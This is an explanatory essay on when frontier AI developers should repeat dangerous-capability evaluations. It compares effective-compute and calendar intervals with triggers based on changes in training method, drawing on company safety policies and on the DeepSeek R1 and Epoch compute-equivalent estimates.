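# Reassessing AI models when the training method changes instead of at fixed compute intervals

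## Why models are reassessed, and two ways to decide when

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, test them for abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human help. Because a model keeps changing after it is tested, developers also carry out reassessments, which repeat the tests on a model, or a line of related models, that they have assessed before.

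The early company safety policies based the timing of reassessment on the calendar and on growth in training compute (the amount of calculation used to make a model). Developers could instead reassess whenever a training run introduces a new kind of learning, even if the run is small. The two schedules can give very different dates because of how developers make a model.

### From pretraining to a working system

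Developers begin with pretraining. They train a neural network on an enormous body of text and code, often with images and audio, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next piece of the data well. This stage has usually taken most of the compute. The resulting network contains a lot of information but tends simply to continue whatever text a user types.

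Post-training makes the model useful. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries tasks, a person or a program scores the results, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The task can be a single mathematics problem or a long job in an agentic environment, where the model takes many actions with tools such as a terminal or a browser before it is scored.

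Developers can also improve a model without changing its weights. They can give it a search engine, write software that breaks a job into steps and feeds the results back (scaffolding), or let it reason at length before it answers, which spends compute when the model is used instead of during training. A single pretraining run can therefore lead to a family of systems with quite different abilities. EU guidance treats the family as one model, counting anything a provider develops downstream of a large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, reproduces the passage in its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025).

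### What the tests measure

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines a dangerous-capability evaluation as a test of whether a system is approaching, or has passed, a level of ability that makes severe harm possible. According to the paper, testers rely on proxy tasks, which stand in for the harmful act and give strong evidence about it.

Developers fix the level in advance and call it a capability threshold. It works as a conditional promise. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said in 2023 that if a system showed certain dangerous capabilities, the company would not deploy it or train more powerful ones until certain safeguards were in place. Anthropic has since loosened the second half of that promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which the company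 does not commit to following alone. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve company policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds.

A threshold usually refers to a particular kind of user, because the same model helps some people more than others. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, gives the example of a model that can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges. Such a model leaves a novice far from a weapon but may matter much more to a state programme that already has the equipment. Anthropic's current thresholds for chemical and biological weapons also specify the user. One covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, and another covers a well-resourced team that could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists.

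The tests differ a good deal in cost. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes three common types:

- A relative capability assessment compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe, mostly on automated benchmarks. It takes days.
- A bottleneck assessment checks for a specific skill that experts believe stands between an attacker and serious harm, such as practical laboratory technique. It takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if something worrying turns up.
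- A threat simulation assessment has people act out a large part of an attack in a safe form, with and without the model, and measures the difference. The Forum considers these so demanding that it may not be feasible to run one for every model.

In all of them, testers have to try to bring out the most a model can do, which the field calls elicitation. They may remove the model's trained refusals, fine-tune it on related tasks or build better scaffolding, but they can never be sure they have found everything. OpenAI's policy, in the extract that METR reproduces, treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge later.

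### Why a result goes out of date

That caveat explains much of the need for reassessment. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might argue that a system is safe, uses the example of GPT-2, an early and weak OpenAI language model. It considers GPT-2 unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but says it is difficult to rule out that later advances in scaffolding will make AI systems dangerous. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) recommends that testers use the best post-training enhancements available. This helps, but testers can't use enhancements that are invented six months later. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model can fail a bottleneck assessment with today's tools and pass the same assessment with tools released next year.

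During training, developers run automated checks that use few resources, but full assessments are harder to run continuously. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) gave several reasons: developers train models in discrete sizes, evaluating a half-trained model takes extra effort, and a serious evaluation probably requires fine-tuning first. A half-trained model may also look weaker than it soon will be, because it has not yet gone through the later stages of training.

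Computing costs seem to be the smaller part of the problem. Anthropic's 2023 plan for testing autonomous abilities allowed roughly $1,000 per attempt, with ten attempts at each of five example tasks, or $50,000 at most. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* cites an estimate of $30 million to $90 million for the compute that trained GPT-4. The human work is harder to speed up. Someone has to read the transcripts and work out why the model failed, and biologists or security specialists have to judge the answers. *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from the AI news publication Transformer, likewise describes manual probing by researchers as slower and more expensive, though still able to measure improvements.

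Capability will grow in the gaps between assessments, so developers keep a safety margin between the capability they have assessed and the level at which stronger safeguards become necessary. In practice, they count the test as "reached" at a level somewhat below the one that worries them.

How large the margin must be is a matter of simple arithmetic. Suppose compute may grow by a factor *g* between two assessments and by a further factor *t* while the second one is under way. A model that only just stayed below the alarm the first time could then be *g × t* times larger by the time the next result comes in. A margin *m*, in the same units, is sufficient if

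*m ≥ g × t*.

In 2023, Anthropic chose *g* = 4 and *m* = 6, so *t* = 1.5. Training could continue during the tests as long as compute grew by no more than 50%.

The margin is measured as a multiple of compute, but the danger depends on what the model can do. The margin therefore protects people only if a given multiple of compute adds no more than a predictable amount of capability. If a new training method improved a model as much as a sixfold increase in compute would, a single run could use up the whole margin between two assessments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* mentions margins in months as a second common practice. These have the same problem, because capability could grow unusually fast in a single month.

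### The two rules

A compute-interval rule requires reassessment each time training compute has grown by a set multiple, such as 4x, since the last assessment. Policies usually use effective compute, which adjusts training compute for algorithmic efficiency by counting how much an older method would have needed for the same result.

A method trigger is a rule that requires a model to be reassessed when its training method changes. The method changes when the model learns from a different signal or type of data, in a different environment, or with different tools. More training with the same method does not count as a change, regardless of the amount.

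Suppose a developer has assessed a model trained with 100 units of compute. It now uses 5 more units on a kind of RL it has never tried, in which the model works in a terminal for hours at a stretch. Raw compute has grown only 1.05x, so a 4x interval does not require reassessment, but a method trigger requires it as soon as the run is scheduled. If the developer had instead used 500 units to train a larger model with the old method, only the compute interval would have required reassessment.

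A reassessment interval set in effective compute should in principle account for changes in training method, because effective compute is defined to include the gain from a better method. A perfect measure would include that gain for the 5-unit run. In practice, the interval may miss such changes, depending on how effective compute is measured. In 2023, Anthropic gave a model's error in predicting text as an example of a measure, and that error may barely change when a model learns to operate a terminal.

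A developer can use both rules by combining a method trigger with a backstop interval, which is a maximum time or compute growth after which reassessment is due even if no method change has triggered one.

### Where the idea comes from

A search of the web and research preprints found no paper or policy that presents the method trigger as a standalone proposal. Its parts appear separately in company policies, the EU's code of practice and criticism of rules based only on compute.

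Anthropic's 2023 policy already made some allowance for changes in method. Besides testing at every 4x increase in effective compute, the company promised to test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tooling. A later version, since replaced, changed this interval to six months' worth of accumulated improvements. The company explained that it used calendar time as a proxy because it had no metric for the improvements' effect.

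Other developers refer to the changes more directly. In the policies that METR collected, Amazon promises to re-evaluate deployed models before any major update that could meaningfully enhance their capabilities, and Google DeepMind may evaluate capabilities after it finishes a pretraining or post-training run. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, quotes a clause under which a company repeats its risk assessment when "components are significantly modified". The graders accept that the clause implicitly covers progress in post-training, but they give a score of only 10% on that item, partly because they see no sign of a safety margin.

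Public rules also allow this approach. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, asks developers to run light evaluations at "trigger points" they choose and to justify the choice. These can depend on time, training compute, stages of development, compute at the time of use, or what the model has access to. METR's template shows how a company might write this down, with light tests at every doubling of effective compute, after every post-training phase and before the model receives new tools. It is the clearest example among these documents of both kinds of rule in one clause, though METR does not present it as its recommendation.

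Most of these clauses are not quite method triggers. "After every post-training phase" applies to routine phases as well as novel ones. Amazon's clause depends on how an update could affect capability, so the developer has to predict the effect before deciding whether to test for it. The closest match is a practice described by the Frontier Model Forum, in which research and assessment teams review planned runs together and identify those likely to produce a jump in capability. They consider expected compute, significant architectural or algorithmic improvements, and the modalities (text, images, sound) that the model will support. They do this before the run starts, which is the main advantage of looking at method.

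The case against relying on compute alone comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which argues that regulation of large training runs would not identify enhancements that need little compute. The chairs who drafted the EU chapter object to the EU's fixed threshold of 10^25 operations because they expect it to cover hundreds of models within a few years, most of them no longer at the frontier. Their objection concerns which models fall under the law, and it has little bearing on when to retest a model that is already covered.

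Anthropic, the company that did most to establish the compute interval, has moved away from it. Its July 2026 policy schedules a risk report every three to six months, with an extra analysis when the company publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The section on timing contains no compute multiple. This approach is closer to a capability trigger, a rule that requires reassessment when a quick measurement of the model passes a set value, although Anthropic relies on its own judgement instead of a set value. A method trigger is therefore now worth adopting only if it adds something to a capability trigger as well as to a compute interval. Its most plausible advantage is that it could prompt reassessment earlier, since a developer can measure a capability only once the model has acquired it.

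### What the trigger's value depends on

The case for a method trigger depends largely on whether method changes cause the jumps in capability. If capability mostly rises through many small refinements, none of them new enough to count as a method change, the trigger won't prompt a reassessment while the safety margin shrinks, and a fixed schedule would work better.

Reassessing when the method changes also requires a definition of a new method. Every training run differs from the last in some respect, so the clauses above depend on how "significant" is defined. Under a loose definition, a company that changes its recipe every week would have to start a two-week assessment every week, while a strict definition might trigger an assessment only once in several years.

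A change in training method may be harder for outsiders to detect than an increase in compute. Large amounts of compute leave traces in chip purchases and electricity use, but a change of learning signal may leave none outside the company's own code and records. Companies guard that information closely. Anthropic, for instance, gives training methods as an example of the sensitive details it may redact from its public risk reports.

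Secrecy also makes it easier to evade reassessment. The developer decides how to label each run, and it could introduce a new method gradually, so that no single run looks like a change in method. A developer could also manipulate a compute count, but an auditor with access to the records can recalculate it.

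## How compute and time intervals work

A developer that reassesses at compute intervals needs a measure it can track during training. Engineers can easily calculate raw compute by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's speed, the running time, and the share of that capacity the run uses. But a better training method produces a more capable model from the same number of operations, so the companies that wrote the first interval rules counted effective compute instead, which is much harder to measure.

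### Measuring effective compute

Effective compute *E* is physical training compute *C* multiplied by an algorithmic-efficiency factor *A*:

*E = C × A*

The factor is the number of operations of a reference method that one operation of the new method is worth. If a developer spends 100 units of compute on a method three times as efficient as the reference, the model has 300 units of effective compute. Under a 4x interval, reassessment is due whether the developer quadruples its physical compute, quadruples the efficiency of its method, or doubles both.

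Nobody can observe *A* directly. Researchers estimate it by training models of different sizes with the reference method and recording how the error in predicting text falls as compute rises. The results usually lie near a smooth curve,

*L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b)*,

where *L* is the error, *L₀* is the part of it that no amount of compute would remove, and *a* and *b* are constants that the researchers fit to the data. They then train a model with the new method and look up the point on the old curve with the same error. If the new model used 25 units and the old method would have needed 100, *A* is 4.

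Few outsiders can run matched experiments like this at large scale, so published estimates mostly compare models that different organisations trained for their own purposes. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given level of text prediction halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly 3x a year. The uncertainty range was five to fourteen months, or 5.3x to 1.8x a year. Other estimates published or cited in December 2025 were higher. One was about 6x a year and another was 16x to 60x.

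The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. A benchmark score reflects fine-tuning and RL as well as pretraining, so estimates based on benchmarks can include gains that barely affect text prediction. Estimates also differ in whose progress they measure. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× Per Year* (2025), the source of the highest range, estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Developers who are catching up can copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models. The leading developer has nobody to copy, so it may improve much more slowly from one run to the next.

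The factor may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 in small models. Together they accounted for a gain of less than 10x, while a previous estimate for the period was 22,000x. Most of the gap came from the switch from an older network design to the transformer, whose advantage grows as compute increases. A developer that tests a new method on small models could therefore badly underestimate its benefit to a large one.

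Anthropic defined effective compute by the improvement in a model's performance, so it didn't have to specify *A*. In its May 2025 policy, a *K*-fold increase means that a pretrained model has improved on relevant tasks as much as it would have from multiplying the baseline model's training compute by *K*. The company planned to track this during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets related to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. It described the method as an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

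When a mix of datasets is used, their weights affect when a test is due. Suppose a new kind of training improves a model's coding as much as 8x more compute would, but its science only as much as 1.2x. Weighted equally on a logarithmic scale, the two average to about 3.1x, so a 4x interval would not require a reassessment even though the coding gain was twice that limit. OpenAI (2023) tied the commitments in the beta version of its *Preparedness Framework* to an increase in any one risk category because capabilities in different domains need not improve at the same rate.

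Anthropic's definition also refers to a *pretrained* model, so under the company's plan, gains from later fine-tuning would not have counted towards the 4x threshold. They were instead covered by the rule's six-month time limit. A model trained with a new form of RL after pretraining could have gone most of that time without a full assessment, unless the executive in charge of the policy chose to order one sooner.

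### From a multiple to a date

If effective compute rises by a factor of *R* in total, a developer that reassesses after every *r*-fold increase will do so log *R* ÷ log *r* times, rounded down. A 100x rise therefore requires six reassessments at a 2x interval, three at 4x and two at 6x. At the end of that rise, the developer using 6x would be relying on results from a model with about 2.8 times less effective compute, compared with about 1.6 times less for a developer using 2x or 4x.

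Turning the multiples into dates requires a growth rate. If effective compute grows by a factor *G* each year, the interval comes due every

*12 × log r ÷ log G* months.

The table assumes that physical compute grows 5x a year and combines this with the different estimates of efficiency growth. The 5x figure is near the top of the research group Epoch AI's estimate for frontier models.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute growth per year | 2x interval | 4x interval | 6x interval |
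|---|---|---|---|---|
| None counted | 5x | 5.2 months | 10.3 months | 13.4 months |
| 3x | 15x | 3.1 months | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 6x | 30x | 2.4 months | 4.9 months | 6.3 months |
| 16x | 80x | 1.9 months | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 60x | 300x | 1.5 months | 2.9 months | 3.8 months |

If efficiency improves 3x a year, the most commonly cited estimate, a 4x rule requires a reassessment about every six months. A developer that counted only physical compute would wait more than ten months. If the highest estimate were right and applied to the developer's own models, the rule would require a reassessment every three months. Two companies could adopt the same multiple, measure efficiency differently, and test at very different rates without either breaking its commitment.

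These are averages, and compute grows much faster within a single training run. Suppose a developer last assessed a model trained with 100 units of compute, and now trains one by the same method with 1,000 units over 100 days. The new run reaches 400 units on day 40, so the 4x interval requires a new assessment. Under Anthropic's original margin of 6x, the results have to arrive before the run passes 600 units on day 60, which gives the testers 20 days. Anthropic's later policy aimed to finish the tests and the decision within about a month. If they took that long here, the developer would have to pause training for about ten days or start testing before day 40.

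For the same reason, an interval protects much less if the developer applies it only to finished models. The developer in this example would then test only once, at 1,000 units, after the model had already grown 10x. Anthropic's first policy explicitly included 4x increases in the middle of training.

### The rules as the companies first wrote them

Anthropic (2023) set the pattern by requiring new tests after either a 4x increase in effective compute or three months. For the UK's AI safety summit that autumn, Anthropic described this as testing "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve", leaving out the three-month condition.

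OpenAI chose a shorter interval three months later. It promised to run evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled and at every "major algorithmic breakthrough". The second condition is an early example of a trigger based on training method, although people could easily disagree about which advances are major. The framework had no calendar condition, so only the general promise to evaluate as often as needed would have covered a long series of small improvements to a finished model.

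In May 2024, Google DeepMind said in its first *Frontier Safety Framework* that it aimed to evaluate its models every 6x in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. The compute interval was wider than Anthropic's, but the time limit matched Anthropic's original one. Google DeepMind planned to design its early-warning tests with enough of a safety margin to cover the gap between rounds. An aim is weaker than a commitment, but the structure is the same as Anthropic's, with the compute interval covering larger models and the time interval covering later changes to them.

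The Korean company Naver's *AI Safety Framework* (2024) also set a goal of evaluating systems every quarter, or sooner if a system's performance had increased sixfold. The sixfold threshold is harder to apply than a multiple of compute because performance has no natural unit.

None of the companies derived its multiple from evidence about how much capability a given amount of compute adds. The differences between 2x, 4x and 6x seem to reflect how much testing each company thought it could do. A developer that reassesses its models every time effective compute doubles has to do so twice as often as one that waits for a 4x increase. If effective compute grows 15x a year and each full assessment takes four weeks, the developer using 2x will spend almost a third of the year testing.

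In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month limit, and said the delay had allowed better elicitation (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the company had not explicitly designed its evaluations to establish the promised 6x margin, because it could not make such predictions confidently with its methods. It judged the risk to be minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

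In October 2024, Anthropic kept the 4x compute interval but extended the calendar limit from three months to six. It explained that the shorter limit had pushed its teams towards frequent evaluations at the expense of more thorough testing and better methods. It also stopped specifying a 6x buffer, because evaluation science was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

The new procedure had two stages. A preliminary assessment checked whether a new or existing model was "notably more capable" than the last comprehensively tested model, meaning that it had reached 4x the effective compute or accumulated six months of other improvements. The company would carry out the second stage, a comprehensive assessment, only if the model met at least one of these thresholds. Testers also had to forecast informally how much the results were likely to improve before the next round.

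The policy allowed a shorter interval only when a model was just below a threshold. The Anthropic executive responsible could then limit further training to less than 4x until stronger safeguards were in place. This is sensible, because a model close to a threshold has less room to grow before crossing it. But the limit was optional, and it depended on the assessment being accurate enough to show how close the model was.

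### What became of the rules

In February 2025, Google DeepMind became the first of the three to drop its numeric intervals, replacing them with a plan to evaluate its most powerful models regularly, along with any that might show an exceptional increase in capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, contains neither the 2x rule nor the breakthrough condition, and its list of twelve key changes from the previous version doesn't mention their removal.

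The new framework ties testing to deployment. It applies when a new or updated system has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not address. OpenAI gives several examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release externally
- any agentic system, including significant ones used only inside the company, that substantially advances the capability frontier
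- a significant change in how an existing model is deployed, such as allowing users to fine-tune it
- incremental updates and smaller derived models whose capability has increased unexpectedly

A training run can also be covered before deployment, but only if OpenAI's forecasts and threat models suggest that the model might pose a severe risk during development. The company then chooses a suitable checkpoint to cover. An internal group of senior staff decides ambiguous cases.

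The last example on the list, a small update with an unexpectedly large effect, is the most relevant to a method trigger. OpenAI has to measure the effect to know that it is large, so it runs cheap automated evaluations with pass marks set in advance. A high score can then lead to slower work by experts, which makes this a capability trigger. But the framework's default for derived models is more relaxed. If OpenAI has found that a model does not reach its "High" threshold, a fine-tuned version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. A new fine-tuning method would have to count as such a reason for the default not to apply.

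OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company needed faster tests because advances in reasoning allowed it to improve models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs". The announcement does not connect this to the missing 2x rule, but the two are consistent, because an interval that counts training compute gives little warning of improvements that need little of it.

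Later documents continue in this direction. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It has models go through automated evaluations before deployment and says risk assessment *may* take place at other points in a model's life. OpenAI (2026) published it in May and said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. By August the company was working on another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews when a model moves from research to employee use and again when it moves to public use. These reviews depend on how widely a model is about to be used, regardless of what it cost to train.

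Anthropic kept its compute multiple until February 2026, when it replaced it with a schedule of risk reports every three to six months, set out under the heading "Scope and Timing" and still in force. Each report covers all publicly deployed models and any internal models that could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. This internal group includes at least any models used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. When Anthropic determines that a model belongs to this group, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of how the model changes the analysis. Anthropic further revised these off-cycle updates in May 2026, according to its policy page.

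The new schedule is again based on calendar time, but it governs reports rather than tests. Each report must include capability evaluations for the models it covers, but a model that is still training and has not been deployed, inside or outside the company, is not covered. Under the 2023 rule, that model would have been due for testing at 4x, in the middle of its training run. Anthropic is free to test models during training and may well still do so, but outsiders can no longer work out when from the published timing.

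If a company gives no figure for its assessment interval, outsiders cannot tell when the next assessment is due or whether it is late. Anthropic's three-day overrun in 2024 became known because there was a set deadline.

### Whether compute is the right thing to count

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) is the best-known defence of using compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny. It discusses laws that set a fixed amount of compute, but most of its reasons also apply to intervals. Training compute correlates with capability and risk. Developers can quantify it early, because they have to plan for the chips before a large run begins, and external parties can verify it. Dangerous-capability evaluations lack these practical advantages because they require a model to test and experts to interpret the results.

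When the companies moved from raw to *effective* compute, they made their intervals more relevant to risk but lost some of the practical advantages of using compute. Those advantages belong mainly to *C*, the physical operations, while the closer link to capability comes from *A*. An auditor can compare *C* with chip records and electricity use, but has to trust the developer's own experiments for *A* or repeat them. *A* is also uncertain until the developer has trained something with the new method.

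*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) rejects compute thresholds more generally. It argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing rapidly, and that regulators who rely on it overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Smaller, newer models often outperform much larger, older ones because of better data and training methods. A fixed compute threshold will therefore miss some capable models and catch some weak ones.

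Heim and Koessler concede that compute is an imperfect proxy. They propose using it only as a first filter to select models for closer scrutiny, with evaluations then used to decide what safeguards are appropriate. This seems a good answer when the filter is too sensitive, since the result is an unnecessary test, but it is less convincing when the filter misses a model that needs scrutiny, because nobody then evaluates it.

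Part of Hooker's criticism does not apply to intervals. An interval compares a developer's model with the same developer's previous one, so it doesn't matter if another company used 10^25 operations to train a weaker system. A rule based on effective compute is also meant to count better data and methods. But her point about prediction applies in full. A 4x interval with a 6x margin is safe only if someone can roughly predict the effects of a sixfold increase, and Anthropic's experience in 2024 suggests that its testers could not.

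Developers have begun to scale up inference, the compute that a model uses when it runs. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that the consequences depend on whether they spend it at deployment or during training. If they let a deployed model reason for longer on each question, it can do more without any increase in training compute, and rules based on training compute would lose much of their purpose. If they use inference during training, by having models generate long attempts at problems and learn from the best, the effects are harder to predict and could include a form of self-improvement.

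A developer can address the second case by counting the operations that generate the attempts as part of training, but it must then decide how much weight to give them relative to pretraining operations. For the first, it can run its evaluations with a very large inference budget, so the results cover what users will be able to do later. OpenAI does something close to this by testing at the highest-capability settings with the best scaffolding available. This approach only covers budgets that testers can afford, and a state or a large company might spend far more on a single important task.

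A more recent proposal again measures models by their error in predicting text. In November 2026 OpenAI published internal measurements of perplexity, a standard way of expressing that error, for its models before post-training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the release but noted that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

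If that reading is right, an interval based on text prediction would have required very few reassessments along this line of models while they became much more useful. The data are not clean enough to show whether it is right. OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects the measure, and the company admits that it had little unseen text to test on. Ord suspects that the graph's shape may be an artefact, which thezvi doubts but doesn't rule out. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, still considered perplexity a better guide than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

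A fixed time interval avoids all these measurement problems. Anyone can check a date, and the limit applies equally to new training methods, better tools and larger models. But a fixed interval doesn't adjust to the speed of progress. If effective compute grows 15x a year, it grows about 3.9x in six months, close to the 4x that Anthropic used to permit. At 300x a year, the growth rate that follows from the highest efficiency estimate, it would grow about 17x in six months, nearly three times the company's original safety margin.

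## Do changes of training method raise capability without much compute?

A method trigger is useful only if a new kind of training can make a model much more capable while barely increasing its total compute. The cleanest test is to measure the same pretrained model before and after the new training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published enough about its R1 model for outsiders to make that comparison.

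### One base model before and after RL

DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments). It then applied RL directly to this base model, skipping the usual fine-tuning on example answers. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), calls the result R1-Zero. During RL, the model worked on problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and software rewarded it for a correct final answer in the right format, regardless of how it reached that answer.

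The model made 16 attempts at each question, and the software compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

*advantage = (score of the attempt − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group*

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

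Over the run, the model's first-attempt score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 of the 30 problems to about 23. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7%. The model also learned to write much longer chains of reasoning, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches.

The cost was small compared with pretraining. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2,664,000 hours on H800 chips, and extending the length of text that the model could handle took another 119,000. DeepSeek's cost table for R1 puts the R1-Zero run at about 101,000 hours. The whole multiple is therefore

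*(2,783,000 + 101,000) ÷ 2,783,000 ≈ 1.04*.

Total training compute is about 1.05 times the base model's when the later stages that turned R1-Zero into the finished R1 are included. Under a 4x interval, DeepSeek could have used a further 8.3 million chip-hours before reassessing, enough to repeat the R1-Zero run more than 80 times.

The published settings support a figure of this size. The run had 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per attempt until step 8,200 and 65,536 afterwards. Even if every attempt had reached the limit, the model would have generated about 211 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the number in its pretraining data. Each of those tokens takes more compute than a pretraining token, because the model has to generate it as well as learn from it, but this does not bring total compute close to 4x.

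Other developers have used more compute for RL. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists an RL stage of about 258,000 H800 hours for MiniMax-M1, a model from another Chinese company. That is about 9% of what DeepSeek used for all of V3. Published figures may also leave out a good deal of compute. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an openly released American model, describes running each post-training stage several times to find good settings. One fine-tuning stage used four parallel runs, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. A developer that counted only the successful run would miss three-quarters of that compute. Even so, pretraining took most of Olmo 3's chip-hours.

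The comparison has some weaknesses as evidence of new skill. A base model is trained to continue text, so its 15.6% may partly reflect difficulty giving an answer in the expected form. DeepSeek also reports that performance jumped significantly when it doubled the token limit at step 8,200. Few definitions of a new training method would cover that change, since it altered only one setting within a run.

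The benefit also varied across skills. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it in four stages, measuring its performance after each one.

| Training added at this stage | AIME 2024 | SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on thousands of readable reasoning examples | 59.0% | 39.6% | 6.7% |
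| RL on reasoning tasks | 74.0% | 44.6% | 25.6% |
| Fine-tuning on selected model outputs, general text and code-engineering data | 78.1% | 45.6% | 44.8% |
| RL on a mix of reasoning and general tasks | 79.8% | 49.2% | 53.3% |

RL on reasoning tasks brought the largest gain in mathematics after the first stage. The largest gain in code editing came from ordinary fine-tuning with new data. A reassessment trigger that covered new forms of RL but not new types of data would have missed the code-editing gain.

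### Converting a gain into compute

Percentages on different tests are hard to compare with each other, and harder still to compare with a 4x compute interval. In 2023, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement. This measure applies the idea behind effective compute to one enhancement at a time.

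The review covered tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, selecting among several answers, and generating better training data. Most of these enhancements improved results on the relevant benchmark more than a 5x increase in training compute would, and some more than a 20x increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. By these figures, a single cheap enhancement could use up Anthropic's original 6x safety margin.

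The evidence for reassessing models when the training method changes is weaker than it looks. The reviewers ran no new experiments, and they warn that different enhancements help with different tasks. An enhancement that gives a 20x gain on one benchmark may give none on another. Prompting, scaffolding and answer selection also don't change the model's weights, so a rule about training methods would not cover them. The review supports a broader rule of reassessing models after any kind of improvement that takes little compute.

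Epoch AI later applied the same measure to reasoning models, which learn through RL to work through a problem at length before answering. The best-known early example is OpenAI's o1, first released as a preview in September 2024. Epoch's researchers fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models. They used the curve to find the pretraining compute corresponding to o1's score, then divided it by the compute of GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably built o1 from.

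On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, the gain was about 9x. Across other tests and a similar pair of Claude models, the central estimate was about 10x, with a range of 1x to 100x. Epoch thinks the reasoning models probably needed less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from.

With a 4x interval, a 10x gain would trigger a reassessment if the developer measured effective compute on these tests, but a 1.2x increase in raw compute would not. The result is therefore strong evidence against intervals based on raw compute and weaker evidence against intervals based on effective compute.

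Some of the 10x comes from letting the model think longer when it is used. Epoch could separate the effects of training and thinking time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because users can turn its extended thinking on or off, and found that each contributed roughly equally. If two equal factors multiply to 10x, each is about 3.2x, so the training alone would fall just short of a 4x interval. This division is rough, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as much as its predecessor even when its extended thinking is off.

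Epoch calls its estimates highly uncertain. It had to guess which models shared a base, and it ignored other improvements in pretraining, which could make the estimate for reasoning too low. The estimate also depends on the test. With a large thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a mock mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement.

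### Steps in the record score

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, so it can show whether these gains were large by the standards of the whole industry. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human.

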